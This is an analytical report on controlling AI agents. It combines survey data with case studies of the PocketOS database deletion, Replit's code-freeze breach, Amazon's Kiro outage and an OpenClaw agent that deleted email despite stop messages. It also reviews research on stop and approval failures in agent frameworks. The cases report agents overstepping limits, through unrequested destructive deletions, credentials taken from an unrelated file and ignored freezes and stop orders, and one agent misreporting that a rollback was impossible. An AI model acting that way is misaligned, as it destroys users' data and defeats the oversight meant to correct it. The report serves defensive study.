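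Illumio's own survey contains a similar gap. While 84% claimed visibility into AI's access to data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, so at least 35% claimed visibility but did not claim they could audit every action. These answers are less contradictory than EMA's, because a company can see its agents' main activities and still miss some details. Respondents' stated priorities are harder to reconcile, since 69% said that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but only 25% named explicitly defining which actions are permitted as one of their two main controls.

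In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% of respondents had high confidence in their visibility into agents, and 82% had recently found an agent they had not known about. At least half of the respondents must therefore belong to both groups. A company that had just installed a discovery tool could be in both, because finding its unknown agents made it more confident. The overlap would be more worrying at companies that found the agents by accident.

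### What counts as an incident

The share of organisations reporting trouble with AI ranges from 37% to 95%, depending on the survey. The highest figure comes from Trellix's survey, which counted any insider incident in the past year linked to an agent or another autonomous system. Pogorelec points out that this figure doesn't show how many of the incidents were serious. On average, respondents attributed 28% of their insider incidents to AI or autonomous systems and 43% to careless employees and other trusted users.

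Illumio reported that 76% of respondents had experienced an AI-related security issue or "warning sign". The most common, at 35%, was a recommendation that would have created a security risk if somebody had followed it. Such a recommendation involves no unauthorised write. About a quarter reported each of three more direct problems: an agent or tool had connected to systems without approval, AI had accessed data it should not have reached, and AI had produced or triggered an unauthorised action.

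EMA's 65% is more relevant here because it covers agents that acted outside their intended scope or authorised access. More than half of those cases were near misses. The other 29% had a measurable impact. The answer option gave data exposure and financial, operational or reputational consequences as examples of impact. EMA did not break the cases down by type or severity, so a short interruption and a large loss may count equally.

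When Cybersecurity Insiders asked about severity, 37% of respondents said an AI tool had caused an operational issue in the past year; 29% called it a minor nuisance and 8% a significant disruption. These lower figures are probably more useful to a company estimating its chance of serious harm, though the question covered operational problems rather than data theft or fraud.

Reported incident rates can differ considerably between surveys, even when the same organisation runs them. In the Cloud Security Alliance's January 2026 survey, 65% of respondents reported an agent-related incident in the past year. BriefGlance's *AI Agent Security Lags, 53% of Firms Report Scope Violations* gives a figure of 47% for the association's earlier survey, which Zenity commissioned. Claw Times dates that survey to September and November 2025. The rate may really have risen by 18 percentage points in so short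 a time, but the comparison cannot establish this because the surveys used different samples and different questionnaires, each written with a different sponsor.

### How far to trust the answers

A sponsor that sells agent controls has reason to ask questions that reveal missing controls and to publicise the most alarming answers, but those answers may still be accurate. The Cloud Security Alliance's own researchers analysed the data that Token Security paid for, and readers can often correct the headline figures, including the 91% and 72%, by checking the full breakdowns. ISACA, which sells training and credentials in AI governance, has a smaller commercial interest, but its results also show poor preparation.

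The samples are a more serious limit. EMA's 202 respondents worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were already deploying or evaluating agents, and TechInformed reports that 71% of those organisations were headquartered in North America. EMA's results cannot represent small firms or companies that have avoided agents. Even a random sample of 202 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Cybersecurity Insiders gives its margin as 2.8 points, but that accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that people worried about AI were more willing to take part.

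Results for smaller groups are even less reliable. Kiteworks reports that 90% of government organisations lack limits on an agent's purpose, 81% lack network isolation and 76% lack a kill switch. When rounded, these percentages match 19, 17 and 16 respondents out of 21. If the group was that small, one different answer would change a figure by almost five points.

Nobody checked the answers against the organisations' systems, and respondents cannot report incidents they never noticed. Unnoticed incidents would make the incident figures too low, while loose definitions would make them too high. Sinch found that the share of organisations that had rolled back or shut down an agent was higher, at 81%, among those with mature governance. The University of Georgia's account attributes this to their being better able to see when something breaks. An organisation that reports few problems may therefore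 have safe agents or poor monitoring.

For these reasons, the surveys cannot establish what proportion of all companies could stop an agent, or whether that proportion is rising. They do give good reason to believe that many organisations have given AI write access without a reliable way to block a harmful action before it happens. Respondents to several differently worded surveys admitted this weakness in their own organisations, and they had little reason to invent it. Comparisons within a survey are also fairly informative. In Kiteworks' survey, 59% of organisations reported having human checkpoints and 58% continuous monitoring, but 45% reported network isolation, 40% kill switches and 37% purpose limits. Kiteworks sells the less common kinds of control, but its respondents reported on all five in the same survey.

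The favourable answers are as open to doubt as the alarming ones, because the 32.2% who told EMA they could contain an agent within minutes may never have tried it under realistic conditions. Sumeet Chabria, a banking consultant, told American Banker that a kill switch nobody has tested in production "isn't a control". A company can test its kill switch by ordering a harmless agent to stop mid-task, then checking when the last change reached the systems the agent writes to.

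## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and its hosting provider, Railway, published a reply. Crane and Railway agree on the main events but disagree about how much Railway's design was to blame.

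### From a staging task to a lost database

PocketOS was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before making them in production, the live system customers use.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. According to Crane, it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains and did not realise the token could also delete volumes.

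The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions. The request contained the token, the command volumeDelete and the volume's identification number, but nothing to indicate that the volume held production data. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, and PocketOS lost its production database and the backups attached to it. Crane says this took nine seconds, though he doesn't explain what he timed.

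When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession. The explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because models write such explanations after the event and may produce plausible but inaccurate ones. The deletion request itself is stronger evidence, and Railway reproduces the same command in its account.

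### The outage and the recovery

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, which got the firms working again but lacked every reservation and sign-up made since. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

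Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that this took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. Most of the two days between the deletion and the recovery therefore went on getting the right person's attention, although Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that Railway's Sarah Bedell blamed much of the delay on a support engineer who thought someone was already working on the case.

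Published accounts differ on several points:

- Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April, which fits Crane's reference to a Friday afternoon. Leib's report implies 25 April. An incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists it under 27 April.
- The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage. Crane used that figure for the time between the deletion and his post, and the rental firms were already working with old data by then.
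- Chandler reports that PocketOS recovered from the three-month-old backup. That was true of the first restoration, but Crane later confirmed that Railway had recovered the data, and Railway says it recovered everything.

Cursor's account of the deletion is largely missing. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

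### Which controls would have prevented the loss

Crane argues that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

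A token limited to staging would have prevented the loss, because Railway would not have let it delete a production volume. But it might not have met PocketOS's needs, since the token had to work in production if the domains belonged to the live service. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists restrict where a program can act, and he mentions permissions for particular actions only for outside apps that a user authorises. Under the principle of least privilege, the token should have been able to change domains and do nothing else. PocketOS could also have kept the token out of any file the agent could read.

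The API carried out valid deletion requests without asking for confirmation. Requiring the word "DELETE" to be typed might not have helped, since the agent could have typed it. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as one sent to a person by text message. This would probably have prevented the loss, because a person who received an unexpected request to delete a volume would have had good reason to refuse.

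An approval gate in Cursor could have had the same effect. Tech Dev Notes' *Run Modes* (2026), a copy of Cursor's documentation from June, recommends that most people use a setting in which commands on an approved list run immediately, other commands run in a sandbox (an isolated space) where possible, and an automatic classifier reviews the rest. Crane does not say which of Cursor's settings PocketOS used in April. A developer asked for approval would not have known from the volume's number that the request affected production, but the word volumeDelete would have been a clear warning.

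Railway chose to delay deletions rather than require confirmation. Its dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, while the API deleted them immediately. Railway's staff knew about this difference. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), posted by a customer eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, describes deleting the wrong production volume with the same command. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

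On 1 May, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that volumes deleted through the API would also be recoverable for 48 hours. One customer, meirelon, mistook the 48-hour delay for a fault and kept repeating the deletion (*Detached volumes can't be deleted*). If Railway had made this change before April, PocketOS might still have gone offline briefly but could have restored its data.

Crane's third complaint concerns the backups. He quotes a line from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies offsite in case of disaster. Either way, PocketOS could not access a recent backup by itself.

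Independent daily backups would have limited PocketOS's loss to at most about a day of reservations instead of three months, though they would not have prevented the deletion. The backups would have needed their own credential, because the agent's token reached everything in the Railway account. PocketOS eventually recovered its data from Railway's own copies, but customers could not count on that. When antjanlaban asked for any snapshot that might exist, the employee did not offer one.

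The agent also had written rules, and it quoted one that forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for managing versions of code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover deleting storage at a hosting company. A broader rule might have made the deletion less likely but could not have ruled it out, because a model receives a rule as text and can still produce a command the rule forbids. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

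### Why no one could have stopped it in time

A faster stop would have meant fewer wrong refunds from the refund agent, but at PocketOS a single write did all the damage, and it passed its commit point as soon as Railway carried it out. Crane responded in ten minutes, which was quick for a person but more than 60 times as long as the deletion took. A kill switch that worked within a second would have helped only if somebody had used it before any sign of a fault.

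Stopping an agent can save more when the damage consists of many small actions. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it worked at a steady pace, stopping it after 30 seconds would have saved about 70% of the files, but only someone already watching could have done so in time.

When a single call can destroy everything, safeguards have to be in place before the agent makes it. A token with narrow permissions blocks the call, and an approval requirement holds it until someone approves it. Delayed deletion accepts the call but doesn't make the deletion permanent until two days later, which gives people time to react. With that delay, Crane's ten-minute response would have been fast enough.

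### Replit's code freeze

An earlier deletion shows more clearly how a written rule differs from an enforced limit. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the coding platform Replit when its agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune reported. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning nobody was to change the live system. He says he told the agent to freeze at least a dozen times, according to CPO Magazine.

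The freeze was only an instruction and did not change the agent's permissions, so the database still accepted the agent's commands. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll back the deletion, but he recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now change the development database but has access only to a read-only copy of the production database. Under an older arrangement, development and production could share one database. The agent can still affect production indirectly, because if it removes a column from the development database, the column is also removed from production when the user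 publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

With this separation, an agent that ignores a freeze still cannot write directly to production. But an enforced limit works only on the route it covers. Railway's 48-hour delay covered the dashboard but not the API. According to a reply in *Critical incident*, a Cursor forum thread about another deletion, one of Cursor's protections for outside files covers its editing tools but not terminal commands, including those that delete files.

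The same problem affects Railway's advice that agents connect through its MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. Abdelwahab claims that an agent using the server cannot "go rogue". It may well be safer, but it does not stop an agent from finding an old token on the computer and calling the API directly, as PocketOS's agent did.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

Amazon has defended its own coding agent, Kiro, by blaming access settings. In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had a 13-hour interruption to a system that shows customers their cloud costs. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*).

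Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their users, with the same permissions. The engineers had also not required a second person's approval, which is normally needed.

In a public reply, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It stressed that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon had told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

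The newspaper also reported a second AWS outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called that report "entirely false", and an AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The December outage is better established because Amazon confirms the interruption and the excessive permissions, but only the unnamed sources say that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

### Whether agents create a new risk

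Amazon's defence is part of a wider dispute over whether agents create a new risk or expose old failures of access control. The best evidence that the failures are old is that the same weaknesses can cause losses without an agent. Antjanlaban's post does not mention an agent, and Railway's API would have deleted the wrong volume for anyone with a valid token. Madden (2026) calls such losses "tool failures" in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, written for Prisma, a database software company with an interest in selling better tools.

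The remedies support this view, since none of them depends on a better model. Railway delayed deletions, Replit separated its databases and AWS required peer review. In another case that Chandler describes, a Claude Code agent deleted the production database of the education site DataTalks.Club. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, added more backups, daily restore tests and deletion protection, but did not change the agent.

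Agents arguably pose a new risk because they reach old weaknesses in ways people seldom would. An employee who encountered a credential mismatch during a test would be unlikely to search unrelated files for a key and use it to delete storage. Abdelwahab himself argues that agents act on an interpretation of the task that can drift, and that they often misjudge how much damage a command can do. Crane told Leib that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop", and existing controls could rely partly on people hesitating before a dangerous step.

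Using a more capable model does not reliably solve this. Crane pointed out that PocketOS had used Anthropic's flagship model, Claude Opus 4.6, although Chandler notes that it was the flagship only until mid-April. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a production environment for a test one and wiped a database. Backups saved only part of the data.

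There is little evidence on whether agents make such mistakes more often than people. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no sign that errors were more common with AI tools, but it sells those tools. Chandler cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, which counted 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which AI systems took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. Nobody can calculate an error rate from that count to compare with people's without knowing how many tasks the systems performed.

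Amazon is probably right that better access controls would have prevented its outage, and they would probably have prevented PocketOS's loss too. But agents can still increase the risk by doing more tasks, even if they are as careful as people. Suppose that anyone holding an overly broad token causes a serious deletion once in 10,000 tasks. Engineers who perform 1,000 such tasks a year would cause an average of one deletion a decade, while agents that perform 100,000 with the same token would cause ten a year. A permission that was tolerable for a few engineers may be too dangerous to give to agents.

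## The email agent that kept deleting after it was told to stop

PocketOS lost its database in a single call, before anyone could react. In February 2026, another agent kept deleting email for about three minutes while its owner, Summer Yue, watched and told it to stop. Her job as director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs was to make AI systems act as people intend.

The agent was OpenClaw, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes as an open-source agent, released in November 2025, that runs on the user's own computer and connects to chat apps. Yue's copy ran on a Mac mini, and she messaged it from her phone.

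The inbox was Yue's own, not a company system, and the account of what happened comes from her. TechCrunch said in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it could not independently verify her account, and PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real.

### Four messages in three minutes

The agent had worked well for weeks on what Yue called her "toy" inbox. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced, she then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

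Yue's screenshots show the agent running commands to clear the inbox. It labelled one of them a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February except messages on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, so she ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which she told the agent that it had not stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host".

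Reports differ on how many emails she lost. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) gives more than 200. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* gives "hundreds", while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" them. Some of the loss may have been temporary, because the command moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days.

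Two separate things went wrong. The agent lost the instruction to wait, which let the deletions begin, and Yue's messages failed to end them.

### How the agent lost the instruction to wait

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The user's instructions, every email the agent reads and the result of every command take up space in it. When the window is nearly full, the agent's software replaces the conversation with a summary written by a model. This is called context compaction. Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the summary left out her instruction.

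That explanation is plausible, but she was not certain of it. Before the incident she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and she said she might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

An experiment based on her case shows that compaction can have this effect. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent tools to list, read and delete email, and asked it to suggest deletions but not act until told. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025. After compaction, it received a scripted message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards.

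The rule remained in only 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%) and in two of the 25 where it remained (8%). When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions. The missing rule therefore explains most of the deletions but not all, since a model can break a rule it has just read.

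Wang and colleagues also planted 15 different rules in long conversations, and the summaries kept 17% of them on average. Marking a rule as important helped somewhat. More than 90% of the rules survived when a separate small model read only the user's messages, kept a list of the rules in them and added that list to the summary.

Newer models keep more instructions in realistic use, but they still tend to lose prohibitions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. The summaries kept 81% of the instructions. They dropped 6% of those about what to build, but 37% of those about what the agent should not do or touch.

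Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include prohibitions. An agent can also reread its own files to see what it was building, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. Yue's instruction existed only there, and the agent could go on sorting her email without it.

The losses build up because the model writes each new summary from the previous one. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth omitted about two, even though the software instructed the model to preserve constraints. Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS had used, omitted the fewest.

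### Why the stop messages did not work

OpenClaw had a stop command that ended the agent's run without going through the model. It worked only if the whole message was "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. The old list appears in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the code change that later extended it. None of Yue's four messages matched. PC Gamer quoted a reply on X telling her that "stop" by itself would have worked. That fits the code, but it means a person in a panic had to send one of those exact messages.

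OpenClaw treated any other message as ordinary chat. *streaming and queue mode*, a user's notes stored in March 2026, describes a default setting called "collect", which held new messages until the agent finished its current run. If Yue's copy used that default, her orders stayed in a queue while the agent was deleting, and the model could not have read them. Reports that the agent ignored her would then be misleading.

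OpenClaw's developers have since changed both parts of this. The code change added more stop phrases, including Yue's last two messages word for word. OpenClaw still treated her "Do not do that" as chat at first, but the phrase is now on the list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, along with common phrases in several other languages. That list no longer includes "wait". However long the list gets, someone will eventually type a phrase that isn't on it, such as "leave my inbox alone".

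Ordinary messages now default to "steer", according to OpenClaw's *Command queue*. In this mode, the software passes a new message to the model during the run instead of holding it until the end. It adds the message to the conversation as user text before the next call to the model, according to OpenClaw's *queue steering*. The message arrives sooner, but the agent's next action still depends on how the model responds to it.

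A steering message normally reaches the model only after any running tools finish. One of the commands in Yue's screenshots carried the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If a single command loops through an entire inbox, the message may not reach the model until the inbox is empty. Users can instead choose "interrupt" mode, in which any new message ends the current run, even a harmless question.

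A gap remains for programs the agent has started in the background. Under OpenClaw's instructions, the user ends one of these by asking the agent to kill it, so the order goes through the model again.

### When the message does reach the model

Suppose the software delivers a message promptly. The agent may still fail to change course. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this in April with 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. They studied three kinds of interruption:

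- In an addition, the user supplies a detail missing from the original request.
- In a revision, the user corrects a mistake in it.
- In a retraction, the user withdraws a requirement.

The researchers first ran each task without interruption to see how many actions the agent took. They then replayed the run to the 60% mark, inserted the user's message and let the agent continue. Every message changed the correct answer, so an agent that ignored it would usually fail. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed as finally requested, calculated from the published outcome counts.

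| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 (the paper names two versions) | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |

The messages had some effect. Claude Opus 4.5 met the final request in 54% of the revision tasks when it received a correction, and in 2% when it did not. In the retraction tasks, it met the request 30% of the time without the message, because an agent that follows an unnecessary restriction can still get the right answer.

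Zou and colleagues report that agents often continued with outdated assumptions, but they do not give a separate rate for this. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 45% to 48% of tasks, which is an upper limit on how often outdated assumptions caused it to fail, because some tasks were probably too hard for it even without an interruption.

In one of their examples, a user asked an agent to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, then added partway through that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's search form and reported times for the wrong route. An email agent could likewise reply that it has stopped while a script it started keeps deleting emails.

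All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may adapt better. The study tested changes to a task, not orders to stop, and "stop" is easier to understand than a new starting point. Its results therefore cannot show how often an agent would disobey a stop order, but they give companies little reason to rely solely on the model understanding a stop message.

### What a reliable stop needs

A reliable stop must act on the program that runs the agent, so that it works whatever the model has read or decided. A button is better than a phrase, because nobody has to remember the wording. Pressing it should end the run, clear the queue and kill any background programs the agent has started. Even then, some work may keep running, depending on how the agent's framework handles cancellation.

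The stop control also has to work from wherever the operator is. Yue had to run to a computer to use the control that worked. A company's agent is more likely to run on a server that the support staff cannot log in to. If the agent tidies a shared mailbox, the first person to notice missing messages may be a clerk on the evening shift, who needs a stop button on a phone and permission to use it. That permission is easy to overlook. In OpenClaw, stopping a shared session cancels only the work that the person is authorised to stop, so a colleague's work could continue.

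Finally, neither stopping the agent nor making it wait for approval should depend on text in its context or memory. Windows Central reported that after the deletions, Yue's agent apologised and saved a "hard rule" to its memory to show its plan and get approval before acting. A saved rule may survive compaction better than a chat message, but the model still has to read and follow it.

A company can enforce the rule through permissions instead. It could give the agent a read-only credential, which is enough for suggesting deletions, and have an ordinary program delete the messages a person has approved. The agent would then be unable to delete messages itself, even if compaction erased the instruction to wait.

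The same arrangement suits a customer database. An agent that looks for duplicate records could read the customer table and write its proposed merges to a separate list. A staff member would approve the merges before an ordinary program applied them. Some agents have to write directly, for instance to update addresses as customers send them in. For those, the stop button should also block the agent's database account, so that a script still running after the agent stops cannot make new changes.

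A small trial may not show whether any of this works. Yue's agent worked well for weeks on a toy inbox because the inbox never grew large enough to trigger compaction. A company should test its stop button on a full-sized copy of its mailbox or database, after the agent has gone through several compactions.

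## A test of approval, cancellation and timeout controls in six agent frameworks

A stop control that acts on the software avoids the problem Yue had with chat messages, but it may not stop every action. Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that calls the model, runs the tools and provides controls for pausing or ending the agent's work on a task. Khan, an independent researcher, tested these controls in six open-source frameworks for *Stop Means Stop*, published in July 2026. In all six, an action could take effect after someone had reason to think they had stopped it.

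### What the controls appear to promise

Khan tested four promises that he thinks an operator would read into the controls:

- While a run waits for approval, none of its gated actions takes effect.
- An action that a person rejects never takes effect.
- When a run resumes after a pause, each action takes effect at most once in total.
- After the software reports a cancellation or timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

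No framework makes these promises formally. Khan infers them from the names of the controls, the vendors' documentation and advice written for developers. LangGraph's documentation describes its approval feature as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", where the graph is the whole workflow. A reply to MSJavaScript in *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow* likewise says that the pause command stops a run and that a developer cannot hold one part while the rest continues. Khan found that other parts can continue during a pause. He calls this a mismatch between what operators expect and what the software does, and leaves the maintainers to decide whether it is a bug.

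The framework tests involved no language model, so any failure came from the framework and not from a model's choices. Khan wrote small workflows from ordinary functions and had each "effect" add a line to a log that showed when and how many times it happened. He decided in advance what would count as a failure, and each result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

### Four ways a stop can fail

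The first failure occurs because frameworks can run several actions at once. Suppose the shop's agent needs a manager's approval for refunds but not for emails:

- 10:00:00: The model requests a €40 refund and an email confirming it, both in the same turn.
- 10:00:01: The framework holds the refund for approval and sends the email.
- 10:05:00: The manager rejects the refund, but the customer already has an email saying it is on its way.

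The manager could not have prevented this by deciding faster, because in Khan's tests the neighbouring action always finished before the framework returned control to the program that could deliver a decision. He also built a version that sent a real web request, which arrived 512 milliseconds before the rejection. That gap was the delay he had written into the test.

The second failure can double a payment. Suppose that one step of the workflow refunds the kettle and then asks the manager to approve a €10 voucher as an apology:

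- 10:00: The step issues the €40 refund and pauses for a decision on the voucher.
- 10:05: The manager approves the voucher.
- 10:05: The framework restarts the step from the beginning, which issues a second €40 refund before the voucher.

This happens in LangGraph because it saves progress only between steps. According to a reply to CxyZyr in *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution*, if someone cancels a run partway through a step, LangGraph goes back to the last saved point and runs that step again. It also runs the step again when it resumes after an approval. LangGraph's documentation mentions this, so a careful developer can put the refund and the voucher in separate steps.

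In the third failure, the software reports that a run has ended while one of its tools is still working:

- 10:00:00: The refund tool starts preparing a payment.
- 10:00:02: An operator cancels the run, and the software reports that it is cancelled.
- 10:00:04: The tool sends the payment.

The payment was still in the shop's own software when the operator cancelled, so it had not passed its commit point and a better control could have stopped it. Stopping work already handed to another system is a separate problem.

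Timeouts can fail in the same way. A developer might allow the refund tool 30 seconds:

- 10:00:00: The tool starts.
- 10:00:30: The software reports a timeout.
- 10:00:40: The refund goes through.

Anyone who takes the timeout to mean that the refund failed may issue it again.

### Results by framework

The table gives Khan's results for the versions he tested. LangGraph appears twice because it has separate editions for Python and JavaScript.

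| Framework | Does an action beside a paused one run? | Does earlier work repeat on resuming? | Can an effect land after cancellation? | Can an effect land after a timeout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, Python 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes on a worker thread; no in async code | Yes |
| LangGraph, JavaScript 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, even in async code | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread; no result for async code | No |
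| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread; no in async code | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread; no in async code | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Not comparable | Not tested | Yes | The effect lands first, then the software reports the timeout |

All five frameworks with an approval gate let a neighbouring action run during the pause. They schedule work in quite different ways, so one programmer's mistake is unlikely to explain this. Khan leaves open whether the cause is a shared design habit or the limits of the languages the frameworks use.

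The frameworks that passed show that the other failures are avoidable. LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI's frameworks keep a record of completed work and reuse it when a run resumes, so no completed work is repeated. OpenAI's framework also raises an error during setup, before the agent has done anything, if a developer tries to put a timeout on a tool that cannot be interrupted.

Whether cancellation works depends largely on how a developer wrote the tool, which an operator pressing "cancel" has no way of knowing. Python can cancel async code at the points where it pauses, such as while it waits for the payment company to reply. Code can also run in a worker thread, a separate line of work inside the same program, which Python has no safe way to interrupt from outside. JavaScript can't interrupt async code already under way, which is why the same tool stopped cleanly in the Python edition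 of LangGraph but not in the JavaScript edition.

LangGraph for Python and Microsoft's framework had no time limit for a whole run, so Khan tested their timeouts by setting one from the surrounding program. *LangGraph 1.2 Deep Dive* reports that LangGraph had added time limits for individual steps in May 2026, before the version he tested. His timeout result does not cover those step limits.

CrewAI's result for approvals also needs correcting. CrewAI's *Tool Call Hooks* describes how a developer can write a hook, a function that runs before every tool call, and have it ask a person for permission. CrewAI's documentation for the release just before the tested one already listed approval gates among the uses of hooks. Khan describes CrewAI as having no approval gate that acts before a tool runs, because its human-input setting asks for feedback afterwards. A user reports the same thing in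 *Human verification before tool execution*, a thread on CrewAI's forum.

So a CrewAI developer can use the hook to require approval before a tool runs, but Khan did not test this. If the hook deliberately blocks the call, the tool doesn't run, but if the hook crashes with any other error, CrewAI ignores the error and runs the tool. A refund would then go ahead without approval because of a bug in the approval code.

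### How often an action runs during a pause

To check that his small workflows were not special cases, Khan generated 1,000 random ones for the Python edition of LangGraph. Each had between three and eight parts, one approval gate in a random place and up to three actions with effects. The outcome depended entirely on where an action stood in relation to the gate:

- All 577 actions in the same step as the gate ran during the pause.
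- None of the 331 actions on a parallel branch but in a later step ran during the pause.
- None of the 363 actions behind the gate ran before the decision.

The gate therefore worked for everything after it. The danger is in the one step that triggers the pause, and a developer who knows this can move risky actions into a later step.

Khan then measured how often models requested a consequential action in the same turn as a harmless lookup. He wrote ten tasks, each with two lookups and one consequential action that a company would want to approve, and ran each task 100 times per model. He then took the three tasks most likely to cause trouble and ran them with four live models connected to a real LangGraph workflow, for 300 runs per model.

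| Model | Requested together, all ten tasks | Highest rate on one task | Ran during the pause, three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 75% | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 90% | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 34% | 26 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | 17% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek (V4-flash, then deepseek-chat) | 0% | 0% | 0 of 300 |

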